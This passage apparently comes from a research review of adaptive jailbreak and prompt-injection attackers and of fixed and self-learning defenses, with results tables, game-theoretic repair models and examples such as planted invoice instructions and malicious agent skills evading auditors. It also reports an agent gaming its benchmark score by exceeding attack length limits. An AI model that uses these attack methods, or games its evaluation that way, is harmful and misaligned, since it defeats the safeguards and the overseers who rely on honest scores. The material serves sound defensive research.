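Happe and Cito (2026) report in *Cochise* that, over several years of their own research, simpler scaffolds with stronger models gradually replaced complicated ones. They complain that published systems combine so many design choices that nobody can tell what each choice adds to a simple agent. Their own agent, Cochise, has just 630 lines of code and keeps its plan and findings for the length of a run. With Claude Opus 4.7, it took over all three sections of a practice company network in three of five runs. An even simpler agent, with no way to manage a long job, broke in during trial runs but didn't get much further. Keeping track of the current job therefore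 seems to matter, even where lessons from earlier jobs may not.

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *A Survey on Agentic Security*. They attribute the offensive power of these agents to the scaffold, because the model alone often refuses the same task when asked directly. But a refusal is little evidence of how skilled the model is, and a scaffold may be essential for getting a model to act without making it any better at attacking.

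Lovelace and colleagues saw an apparent benefit from memory that they attributed to noise. On a practice machine called Tr0ll, the newer of their two systems averaged 9.0 planning decisions without its record of earlier findings and 6.3 with it. But there were only three runs in each condition, and the agent wasn't repeating any exploration that the record could have prevented. The researchers also warn that all three of their main targets have public walkthroughs, which the models may have seen in training. An agent with an empty memory may therefore already know the solution.

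### What a convincing experiment needs

For a fair comparison, the agent without memory should get the same total budget as the agent with memory, including practice. RedEvoAgent's document for MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code took about 1,000 practice attempts on Agent Security Bench: 560 to rank seven tools on 80 cases, 240 to collect attack records and 200 for validation. The 560 ranking attempts alone would probably have led someone to pick the tool that scored 91.8 percent. Compared with using only that tool, the rest of the learning process added little on this target.

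A control with shuffled memory shows whether the content of the notes matters. The MemoAttack experiment used a similar control, in which randomly chosen entries produced about a third of the gain from selected ones. Notes from an unrelated field would have been a stricter control, because even the random entries were about jailbreaking.

Testing an agent on targets it hasn't practiced on shows how far its lessons transfer. RedEvoAgent's test used new requests, but they came from the benchmark it had practiced on and went to the same target model. This is enough to show that the agent didn't just memorize answers. Showing that experience makes an agent more dangerous in general would require targets that differ from the practice ones in the ways real systems do.

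The whole experiment also has to be repeated, including the practice, because a lucky success early on can shape every later note. In five runs with Claude Opus 4.7, Cochise compromised an average of 37.75 accounts an hour, with a standard deviation of 20.13. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference δ when results have a standard deviation σ, a study needs roughly

n = 16 × (σ / δ)²

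runs of each version. If memory raised Cochise's rate by a quarter, δ would be about 9.4 accounts an hour, and detecting it would take some 73 runs with memory and 73 without. At the $21.35 an hour that Happe and Cito paid, hour-long runs would cost about $3,100 in total, before any practice.

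## Learning attackers against defenses that stay fixed

Developers often test a defense by running a published collection of attacks against it and counting how many succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that the prompts in such a collection worked against some earlier model when published. A defense trained on similar prompts can block nearly all of them and still be vulnerable to new ones.

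The test also stops after a refusal, when a real attacker could read the response and change the next attempt. A defense that retains nothing treats the hundredth attempt like the first, even though the attacker by then has 99 responses to work from. An attacker with long-term memory can also use what it learned from other requests or from another customer's copy of the same product.

### The same guards against old and new attacks

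Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, ran both kinds of test to argue for a defense that learns. Ready-made jailbreak prompts from HarmBench succeeded 25.6 percent of the time against the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash with no guard. Llama Guard 3, a model that screens inputs for harm, lowered this to 8.2 percent. SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules in a store of known risks, lowered it to 9.6 percent.

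Two attackers then adapted to each defense. AutoDAN-Turbo worked through 320 HarmBench requests, making up to 50 attempts at each and adding to its strategy library. The other attacker, which *X-Teaming* (2025) introduced, is a team of agents that plans and conducts a whole conversation with the target. According to *ATTCK-R* (2026), GPT-4o scores each of the target's responses from 1 to 5, and a conversation lasts up to seven turns by default. X-Teaming adapts within a request but has no strategy library.

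The table gives attack success rates in percent. DRIFT and GuardAgent are two further defenses. DRIFT isolates planted instructions and checks an agent's tool use against its task, and GuardAgent uses a second model to check each proposed action.

| Target and attacker | No defense | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | DRIFT | GuardAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0 | 97.9 | 93.4 | 79.7 | 87.8 |
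| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0 | 39.9 | 35.2 | 50.7 | 47.4 |
| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3 | 29.3 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 38.4 |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6 | 14.9 | 10.1 | 13.1 | 15.9 |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 19.1 | 19.2 |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 20.8 | 20.9 |

Llama Guard 3 stopped most of the ready-made prompts but made no measurable difference to AutoDAN-Turbo's success against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Part of this contrast comes from the number of attempts. If every request had an 8.2 percent chance of success per attempt, 50 independent attempts would succeed 99 percent of the time. Requests differ in difficulty, so repetition alone would succeed less often, but it could explain much of the jump from 8 to 98 percent.

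Repetition alone probably doesn't explain the result. If each attempt had an 8.2 percent chance of success, about half of the requests would take nine or more attempts, but AutoDAN-Turbo's median against Llama Guard 3 was four attempts on a stream of 100 requests. Its attempts were evidently better than the ready-made ones, but Le and colleagues did not run it with an empty library, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from memory and how much from reading the target's latest response.

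The guards did slow the attacker a little. On the same stream, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 4.1 attempts per success with no guard, 5.7 with Llama Guard 3 and 7.9 with SafeHarbor. On a service that locks accounts after a few suspicious requests, these extra attempts might matter more than one would expect from the success rates.

### The model's share in robustness

The choice of model affected AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate far more than the choice of defense. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Kimi K3 lowered the rate by 79 points, while the best of the four defenses lowered it by 18. But the models' ranking depends on the attack. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded more often against GLM-5.2 than against Kimi K3, while X-Teaming succeeded only about half as often against GLM-5.2 as against Kimi K3. A company that tested these two models with a single attacker could therefore have picked the wrong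 model.

Resistance to jailbreaks also does not guarantee resistance to prompt injection. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 refused nearly everything in the fixed jailbreak tests. But when Le and colleagues planted instructions in the material that agents read during customer-management, workflow and coding tasks, the attacks succeeded 32 to 50 percent of the time against GLM-5.2, 26 to 41 percent against Kimi K3 and 79 to 90 percent against DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

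How effective a guard appears also depends on the model it protects. Suppose a single attempt against a model succeeds 20 percent of the time and a guard blocks half of those successes. Over 50 independent attempts, the guard lowers the attacker's success rate from practically 100 percent to 99.5 percent. If a single attempt succeeds only 1 percent of the time, the same guard lowers the rate from 39 to 22 percent. The table shows a similar pattern. SafeHarbor removed 5 percent of AutoDAN-Turbo's successes against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 24 percent against GLM-5.2 and 37 percent against Kimi K3. Le and colleagues write that success rates on the two stronger models stayed near the undefended rate under fixed defenses. However, X-Teaming's success rate against Kimi K3 fell by a quarter to a half.

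Small differences in the table deserve little weight. GuardAgent appeared to *raise* AutoDAN-Turbo's success against GLM-5.2 by eight points, which suggests how much such results can vary. The attacker's own model may also affect the results. Le and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to attack GLM-5.2 in another experiment. If they also used it for the results in the table, the stronger models may appear robust partly because the attacker was weak.

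### Twelve defenses tested again

The broadest evidence on fixed defenses comes from Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Three of the defenses add or rearrange instructions, three train the model on known attacks, four filter the model's inputs or outputs, and two rely on a check whose details the attacker isn't supposed to know.

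For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used an algorithm with access to the model's internals, others used an attacker model trained during the attack, and others used a search in which a language model revised earlier attempts. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Success rates exceeded 90 percent against most of the defenses. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2 percent with a fixed attack to 96 percent with the search. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge are unlikely to explain the results.

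They ran the search on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant carries out office tasks while reading material that may contain planted instructions. The table compares the search with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack on two of the four models they tested. "Tasks done" is the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed when it was not under attack. All figures are percentages.

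| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks done | GPT-5 Mini, search | GPT-5 Mini, tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 74 | 75 | 72 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 75 | 47 | 76 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 73 | 69 | 75 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 39 | 81 | 42 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 39 | 49 | 54 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 72 | 75 | 77 |
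| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 59 | 56 | 61 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 58 | 71 | 66 |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, but the search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios when the model had no defense. Testing with only the fixed attack would therefore have made the model appear to need no protection. GPT-5 Mini was still the hardest of the four models to attack under every defense, so here too a good deal of the robustness came from the model.

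PIGuard did best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74 to 39 percent. Nasr and colleagues conclude that defenses based on instructions, such as Spotlighting, add no robustness. Their results for GPT-5 Mini don't fully support this, since Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75 to 47 percent. But the search varied a lot from run to run, so this drop may not be reliable.

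On one model, the search succeeded in 76 percent of scenarios without any information about MELON and in 95 percent with full knowledge of how the defense works. An attacker could get such knowledge from the published paper or from notes on an earlier attempt. This is only indirect evidence that memory helps attackers, because the researchers supplied the information themselves. Neither their search nor the attacker they trained carried written notes from one scenario to the next.

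The study left out defenses that make the assistant commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted material. The attacks would have been certain to fail against these defenses in most of the study's scenarios, because planted text can't add a step to that plan. Such defenses suit only some tasks, since an assistant often has to read something before it can decide what to do. But they show that a defense can stay fixed and still stop attacks, provided that its protection doesn't depend on recognizing them.

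### Success over queries

Attackers succeed more often when they can make more queries to the same target, but the gain depends on how they use those queries. The search by Nasr and colleagues could make 800 queries per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. It solved 69 percent of the 29 scenarios that people had also attempted. The participants together solved all 29, and the best individual who tried every scenario solved 75 percent. However, the participants made hundreds of separate starts, while the search made only one per scenario, and the researchers expect several independent searches to do considerably better.

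In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, and few new ones were appearing by the third. The pattern was similar for Fable 5.1. An attacker therefore has limited room to improve by revising its attempts on one request. Memory might help more by improving the first attempt, as SelfOp's skill document did in security tasks.

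Gains from simple repetition seem to level off more slowly. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), about 10,000 attempts per request were enough to jailbreak medium-sized open models on most requests. The success rate did not follow a single power law, which is compatible with the proof by Schaeffer and colleagues but makes it harder to forecast from short tests.

Researchers have also measured how success changes with the number of queries for attackers with long-term memory. MemoAttack needed fewer attempts per request as its memory filled, and Le and colleagues counted AutoDAN-Turbo's attempts against each guard. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) tested a growing library of attack skills under a fixed query budget and found that several skills also worked on other models and on new requests. But none of these experiments compared full and empty memories against the same fixed guard, the comparison a defender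 would most want.

### Success over rounds of revision

A round is a larger step than a query because the attacker submits a complete piece of work, receives a report on it and revises all of it. In *Proteus*, Zhou (2026) measured progress over rounds on agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users install to extend an AI agent. An automated auditor may check a skill before a marketplace accepts it. Zhou tested two public auditors, SkillVetter and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, neither of which changed during the experiment.

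An attempt counted as a success only if the skill passed the audit and then caused real harm in an isolated test environment. Starting from 20 malicious skills, the attacker succeeded within five rounds with 55 to 90 percent of them against SkillVetter and 40 to 80 percent against AI-Infra-Guard, depending on the models. More than half of the successes against SkillVetter came in the first two rounds, while most of those against AI-Infra-Guard came in rounds three to five, and its success rate was still rising when the experiment ended. A one-round test would have overstated the strength of both auditors, especially AI-Infra-Guard, the stricter of the two.

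The auditor's own reports appear to have helped the attacker. In one configuration, the full system reached 85 percent, while a version that learned only whether each skill had passed stopped at 42.9 percent after the second round. Zhou fitted a straight line to each success rate over the five rounds and found a gain of 16 percentage points per round for the full system and 1.4 for the reduced one. The 85 and 42.9 percent figures aren't strictly comparable, because 42.9 percent is three sevenths and so can't have been measured on the same 20 starting skills. Marketplaces could give less detail in their reports, but both auditors are open source, so an attacker can run them privately and read the full reports.

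Of 57 skills that had beaten AI-Infra-Guard, 50 also passed SkillVetter unchanged. SkillVetter let through at least 93 percent of the variants that the attacker developed against it directly, so this result is less alarming than it would be for a stricter audit. Zhou did not test whether skills that beat SkillVetter also pass AI-Infra-Guard. The test environment had no protections of its own, so a well-defended agent might have stopped some of the skills that passed the audit.

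Proteus keeps its log only for the current run, so its curve over rounds shows adaptation without long-term memory. RedEvoAgent kept a document and revised it repeatedly, but each revision followed a batch of different cases. Researchers don't yet have a curve like Zhou's for an attacker that starts its first round with notes from earlier targets.

### Success over attacker capability

An attacker can also improve when someone replaces its model with a more capable one. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four jailbreak methods, including PAIR and TAP. They first removed the attacker models' safety training so that a refusal to take part wouldn't look like a lack of skill. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice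 exam questions they used to measure general capability.

For a single target, success depended on the gap between the two models. Panfilov and colleagues define the gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)),

and their median fit across targets is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

For a target that scores 70 percent and never changes, the formula predicts that an attacker scoring 60 percent will succeed on 17 percent of requests. Predicted success rises to 31 percent for an attacker scoring 70 percent, 54 percent for one scoring 80 percent and 82 percent for one scoring 90 percent. A fixed model therefore becomes easier to jailbreak as better attacker models appear, even if none of them uses memory. For the same reason, Panfilov and colleagues expect human red teams to become less effective as targets overtake them.

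Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted, so the median fit excludes them. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. Exam scores measure skill at attacking or resisting only indirectly. Attack success correlated more closely with social-science scores than with science and engineering scores, perhaps because persuasion matters more in a jailbreak than technical knowledge.

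Later tests are narrower but mostly agree. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) found that off-the-shelf reasoning models could jailbreak weaker models and sometimes models of their own generation. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 95 percent of the time against the small model Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 78 percent for another copy of Qwen2.5-7B. Opus succeeded only 65 percent of the time against itself. On two of the six topics, one of them Holocaust denial, even Opus failed to override a better-protected target's guardrails within five turns. This result, like those for the early Llama models, suggests that safety training can hold against a stronger attacker, at least on particular subjects.

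*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that learned through training. The attacker succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones. The paper also compares it with GPT-5.5 without that training, giving both a scaffold that carries lessons between ten attack tasks. Since both had this memory, the comparison measures the effect of training.

Of the three kinds of curve, the one over capability has the clearest test with stored strategies. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) gave attackers built on DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Gemini models the same frozen database of strategies and tested them against Gemini 4 Argon. Models that were better at finding and exploiting flaws in source code were generally better attackers. A larger Llama model had likewise been a better attacker than a smaller one when both used AutoDAN-Turbo's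 frozen library. Both comparisons varied the model and kept the memory the same, so they don't measure what the memory added.

Panfilov and colleagues caution that their curve may not fit attackers that carry discoveries from one request to the next. A good library of those discoveries might shift the curve in the attacker's favor, as better jailbreak methods did in their data. They also cite a direct comparison in which TAP, which has no long-term memory, did better than AutoDAN-Turbo, the opposite of what AutoDAN-Turbo's developers had found. Learning attackers aren't always the strongest, so a defender who tests against only one attacker may miss the worst case.

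### Automated research as a minimum test

The agents in *Claudini* (2026) write and improve the algorithms that generate attacks, rather than the attacks themselves. They work from more than 30 published methods and the results of their own earlier experiments. The algorithms need access to the target model's internals, so an attacker can use them directly only on models whose weights they have.

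Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that screens messages for harm. On 40 dangerous requests that the agents hadn't seen, the best published method got past it 48 percent of the time. Two independent runs, each of 100 experiments, produced methods that succeeded 75 and 80 percent of the time. The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. The best published method, after automated tuning, succeeded in 82 percent of cases, and the best of the agents' methods succeeded in all of them. The agents had developed those methods on unrelated models and a different task.

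Claudini's agents mostly recombined and tuned known techniques, and they depended heavily on the collection of methods they started with. When Opus 4.6 had only one older method and internet access, its lowest error on the training task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full collection. GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. This is strong evidence for the value of written knowledge, though most of that knowledge came from human researchers, and the comparison covers only one model and a few runs.

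The researchers propose that a defense should be called robust only if it survives this kind of automated research. This is a reasonable minimum, because the attacks that defeat a defense are mostly combinations of published ideas. It would also reduce the advantage developers now get from choosing which old attacks to test against.

It has some problems as a practical standard. Outside testers can't inspect the internals of a closed model, so they would need its developer's cooperation or a different kind of attack. The agents also need supervision. In one run, after Opus 4.6 stopped finding real improvements, it began gaming its score, for example by exceeding the length limit for attacks. Its score on the training task improved a great deal, but its attacks worked no better on new requests. Nasr and colleagues add the more basic caution that failing to break a defense does not prove it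 secure. If Panfilov and colleagues are right about capability, a pass also loses value with each stronger attacker model, so the defender would have to run the test again.

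## Defenses that learn from attacks

Software makers have long patched flaws after an attack, but recent systems automate much of that work. They generalize from a successful attack and apply the lesson to later attempts, sometimes using a written memory much like an attacker agent's. Their ability to keep pace with a learning attacker depends on the defender noticing successful attacks and drawing the right lessons from them.

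### Blocking variants of a known jailbreak

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI developers watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block the whole class each one belongs to, instead of looking for a defense that resists every jailbreak. To test the idea, they gave the defense a few successful examples of each of six jailbreak methods, including PAIR. They then attacked it with new examples of the same methods and with unseen variations on them.

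A handful of examples is too few to train on, so a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each attack method, applied to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using these imitations, and retraining the guard model worked best. After a single example of each method, the retrained guard reduced the attack success rate by 99.6 percent for the original methods and by 93.6 percent for altered versions, averaged over three target models. Text-matching rules also worked well against the original methods but lost more effectiveness against the altered ones. Writing more imitations helped a lot, while using a more capable model to write them usually helped only a little.

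The retrained guard refused few additional harmless queries, though Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because it was trained on user queries from the same collection as the test. They also chose the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker adapted to the retrained guard. They assumed that someone can recognize a successful jailbreak afterward, even if not in time to stop it. Later systems that learn from successful attacks need a similar assumption.

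### How Self-Evolving Defense works

Self-Evolving Defense (SED), which Le and colleagues presented in September 2026, protects an agent without retraining any model. Suppose an agent that pays a company's invoices follows an instruction planted in an email and changes a supplier's bank details. When the episode ends, a judge model reads the whole record, including the results of the agent's tool calls, and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the judge describes what went wrong and cites the evidence. In the experiments, the judge was the same model as the agent, called separately. SED stores nothing from episodes that the judge considers harmless or that ended in a refusal.

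Next, SED turns the harmful episode into one or more policies. Each policy has a name and a description, and states when it applies, which warning signs to look for, how to respond and how the harm happened. In the invoice example, a policy might require the agent to confirm with the user any new bank details that come from an email.

SED then adds the policy to a tree ordered from general rules to specific ones. It compares the new policy with the most similar existing ones and may merge it with a duplicate, place it above a narrower rule or start a new branch. It can also group related policies and write a general rule to cover them, such as one about any change to payment details. The general rule applies on its own, so it may catch a variant that none of the specific rules describe.

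Before the next task, SED picks the three policies closest in meaning to the request, with at most two from the same family. It adds the general rules directly above them and puts everything into the agent's instructions.

### How well the policies hold up

Le and colleagues started SED with an empty memory and had AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming attack it in the same way they attacked the fixed defenses. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and each row includes the rate for the best of the four fixed defenses.

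| Target | Attacker | No defense | Best fixed defense | SED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0 | 79.7 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.0 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3 | 23.1 | 7.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.6 | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.1 | 13.9 | 10.5 |

On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SED let through less than a quarter as many attacks as the best fixed defense. Its lead is much smaller in some other rows. Against AutoDAN-Turbo on Kimi K3, it let through about six fewer attacks out of 320 requests, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

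SED has to be attacked before it can learn. On a stream of 100 requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded ten times, and the earliest successes came while SED's memory was still empty. Its successes took a median of 11.5 attempts, compared with three when the target had no defense. A company could prevent some of the early successes by starting with policies written from past attacks.

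The form of SED's memory affected how well it defended against attacks. When SED stored only records of past attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash 42.3 percent of the time. Turning the records into policies reduced this to 28.1 percent, and arranging the policies in a tree reduced it to 17.8 percent. General lessons had also helped coding agents more than raw logs did. But the SED comparison did not include generic or unrelated safety advice, the kind of control that Qin and colleagues used, so some of the benefit may come from simply reminding the agent to be careful.

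In another test, Le and colleagues froze the memory after 100 requests while X-Teaming continued to attack GLM-5.2. Over the whole stream, X-Teaming succeeded 23.4 percent of the time with no defense, 13.4 percent with the frozen memory and 9.4 percent when SED kept learning. Most of the protection therefore came from lessons from the first 100 requests, although later ones still helped.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, SED also reduced the success rate of prompt injection attacks against DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 49.0 to 0.4 percent. However, Noor and Jiang (2026) point out in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* that SED's released code for this benchmark uses the benchmark's own security check to decide which episodes to store. A deployed system would have no such check and would depend on the judge, so it might learn less reliably.

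SED mostly did little harm to legitimate work. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 89.7 percent of its tasks with or without SED when nobody attacked it, and SED raised completion under attack from 44 to 88 percent. On the harmless tasks in AgentHarm, performance fell from 67.3 to 63.1 percent. When Le and colleagues gave an agent 14 frozen policies that SED had learned from AgentHarm's harmful tasks, the agent refused 5.1 percent of the harmless tasks, up from none.

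### Attackers and defenders that learn together

A defense that waits for real attacks learns only what its attackers happen to try. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) instead had an attacker and a guardrail practice against each other, each building its own library of written skills. The guardrail checks every action an agent proposes and can reject it with a message. The attacker can read that message, as Proteus could read its auditors' reports.

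In one example, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment after the landlord announces an increase, and an attacker adds false bank details to the landlord's notice. If the guardrail blocks the payment change without explanation, the attack fails, but the agent also gives up on the legitimate increase. If the guardrail explains what evidence it needs before accepting a new recipient, the attacker can forge that evidence. A safer message reminds the agent that the user asked to change the amount and not the recipient. The guardrail therefore learns some skills for deciding what to allow and others for wording its rejections.

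FORK's training used 65 pairs of tasks. Each pair puts a harmful goal and a legitimate one in the same simulated environment, so the guardrail can't do well by refusing everything. The attacker makes five attempts at each harmful goal, and a program checks what changed in the environment. Other models then review the results and revise either the attacker's library or the guardrail's, alternating between the two.

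Training only against the newest opponent could bring back weaknesses that older opponents had exposed, so FORK keeps every version. Let M_ij be the share of harmful goals that attacker version i achieves against guardrail version j. FORK chooses a mixture x of attackers and a mixture y of guardrails that solve

max over x, min over y, of xᵀMy.

The attacker mixture has the highest guaranteed success rate against any guardrail, and the guardrail mixture minimizes the success rate of the strongest attacker. FORK also gives every version a small chance of being the next opponent.

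Man and colleagues tested every attacker version against every guardrail version. The attackers' average success rate fell from 51.0 percent against the initial guardrail to 36.5 percent after the guardrail's first update and 32.7 percent after its second. Two further updates brought no overall improvement. The table gives success rates in percent before and after the attacker's next update.

| Guardrail | Attacker before its next update | Attacker after its next update |
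|---|---|---|
| After one update | 35.9 | 37.5 |
| After two updates | 31.2 | 35.9 |
| After three updates | 37.5 | 39.1 |

Each of the three attacker updates brought a gain, but only of one, three and one training pairs, respectively. The second-newest attacker was the strongest against the first three guardrails, while an older one did best against the fourth. These figures come from the training tasks, so they show how the two sides developed but don't measure how well FORK works on new tasks.

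Man and colleagues froze the guardrail's library after its second update, then tested it on new tasks. In 474 scenarios with an attacker that read every message, the guardrail reduced the attacker's average success rate across three agents from 78.4 to 14.1 percent. The strongest alternative defense lowered it to 55.0 percent. With no attacker present, the agents completed about 87 percent of their legitimate tasks, almost the same as without a guardrail.

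Learning contributed less to security than it would appear from these figures. In a separate comparison with a weaker guardrail model, the attacker succeeded 95.0 percent of the time with no guardrail. FORK's starting instructions and a fixed rejection message reduced this to 30.3 percent before any learning. With the learned library, the rate was 31.1 percent, but the agent completed 68.4 percent of its legitimate tasks under attack, up from 58.6 percent with the fixed message. When the guardrail explained its rejections without learned skills, the attacker succeeded 39.3 percent of the time. Learning mainly let the guardrail give useful explanations with little loss of security. Each version went through training only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

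EvoSafety also trains an attacker and a defender against each other, but it changes their weights. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a small defense model with a memory of successful attacks. For each input, the defense model looks up the two most similar attacks and writes a short safety message. The system can either show this message to the target model before the input or use it to decide whether to block the input. The same defense model can protect different targets because it doesn't change the targets' weights.

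When the targets read the safety messages, attacks succeeded 11.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 19.9 percent under the best competing defense. Against attack methods used in EvoSafety's training, switching off the memory roughly doubled the success rate, from 6.5 to 12.8 percent. Adding recent attack prompts to the memory without retraining lowered the average across all methods from 11.6 to 9.2 percent. Most of that improvement came from an attack method that was new to the defense, whose success rate fell from 18.1 to 12.2 percent. However, if the added prompts closely resembled those in the test, the improvement is little evidence of protection against attacks that are still unknown.

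In blocking mode, EvoSafety stopped 99.6 percent of attacks and rejected almost none of the harmless inputs. But the harmless inputs were mathematics problems and exam questions, and a pharmacist's question about dangerous doses would be a harder case. The test attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected targets, and an attacker that adapts to EvoSafety might do considerably better.

### Repairing the conditions behind attacks

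Another approach is to fix the weakness behind a whole class of attacks. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) sorted successful attacks on coding agents into families by why they worked. In some, the agent accepted a claim of authority without checking it. In others, the attacker split a harmful change into steps that each looked harmless. The researchers wrote one repair for each family, such as checking authorization before a privileged action or considering the combined effect of several steps.

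They then repeated the attacks against three models, each running in both Claude Code and Codex. Together, the repairs lowered the average attack success rate from 76 to 35 percent. Llama Guard 3, the best general defense in the comparison, left it about 14 points higher than the repairs did. The repairs worked less well against attacks that presented harmful requests as fiction or imitated a trusted source, perhaps because these attacks depend on how the model interprets a situation, which is harder to check with a rule.

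About a third of the attacks still succeeded after the repairs, even though Mao and colleagues had written the attacks before the repairs existed. An attacker who knew about the repairs could look for a way around them. The comparison also covered only attacks, so it did not measure whether the repairs made the agent refuse legitimate work.

### Can repair ever be complete?

An earlier proof showed that guardrails will always let some attack through if nobody updates them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, examine what changes when defenders can update them. Suppose the possible attacks form an endless list, and the defense in round t stops the first t of them. Every version of the defense misses some attacks, but a later version stops each of them. If the list is finite, no attack on it works once the defense covers the last one.

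Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defense will almost surely reach this point under three conditions. In every round, each attack that still works must have at least some fixed chance ε of discovery. The defender must repair every discovered attack by the next round, and later updates must not undo earlier repairs. A given attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. With N attacks on the list, the probability that any of them remains is at most

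N(1 − ε)^t,

which approaches zero as t grows.

Suppose an expense-filing agent has 12 weaknesses. In each round, testers try one of the 12 at random and repair it if it still works. Each weakness has a 1/12 chance of being tried per round, so the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most 12 × (11/12)^t, which drops below 5 percent after 63 rounds. Repairing all 12 takes about 37 rounds on average, including 12 to find the last one. If the weaknesses fall into three families of four and each repair fixes a whole family, the average drops to 5.5 rounds. This reduction is the mathematical case for repairing the causes that weaknesses share, as Mao and colleagues tried to do.

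The result still holds if repairs sometimes fail, as long as each attempt has a fixed chance of working. If half of the repairs work, the average in the example doubles to about 74 rounds.

Losing earlier repairs is more serious. Suppose each repaired weakness has a 1 percent chance per round of coming back. In the long run, each weakness is open about 11 percent of the time, so on average 1.3 of the 12 are open at any moment. FORK's results suggest that this happens in practice. One older attacker succeeded 31.2 percent of the time against the guardrail after two updates. Against the next version, it did at least as well as the newest attacker, which succeeded 39.1 percent of the time. The update had apparently made the guardrail weaker against an attacker it had already faced.

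Discovery may be the hardest condition to meet. A judge that misses half of the successful attacks at random only slows learning, but if it always misses one kind of attack, ε is zero for that kind and the defense never learns to stop it. The chance of discovery may also shrink as testers lose interest. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender will still find an attack eventually if the chances in successive rounds add up to infinity. Starting in round 2, a chance of 1/t in round t is enough, but with a chance of 1/t² the attack has a 50 percent probability of never being found.

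Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, tries to reduce such blind spots in the guard model it sells. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for groups of at least 30 conversations whose meaning is far from anything in the guard's training data. Security staff then decide whether each group represents a new kind of harm, a harmless change in how customers use the product, or noise. This can reveal harmful content that nobody had thought to look for, but a rare attack may never form a group of 30.

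The list of attacks may also be infinite, because longer conversations, new tools and new permissions make new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender can eventually block each attack on a growing list, even though some attack remains open at every moment. Eventual repair offers little protection against an attacker who keeps searching for attacks that still work. When a defender discovers an attack through a real incident, the repair can prevent only later incidents.

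The second half of their analysis asks how much protection is worth buying. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a choice and the other responds after seeing it. The defender chooses the rate m at which it finds weaknesses before an attacker does, and the rate μ at which it repairs them after a break-in. The attacker then decides how much effort to spend. Let v be the value of each unit of time inside the system, c the cost of a unit of effort, and r the rate at which effort leads to discoveries. The attacker doesn't bother to attack if

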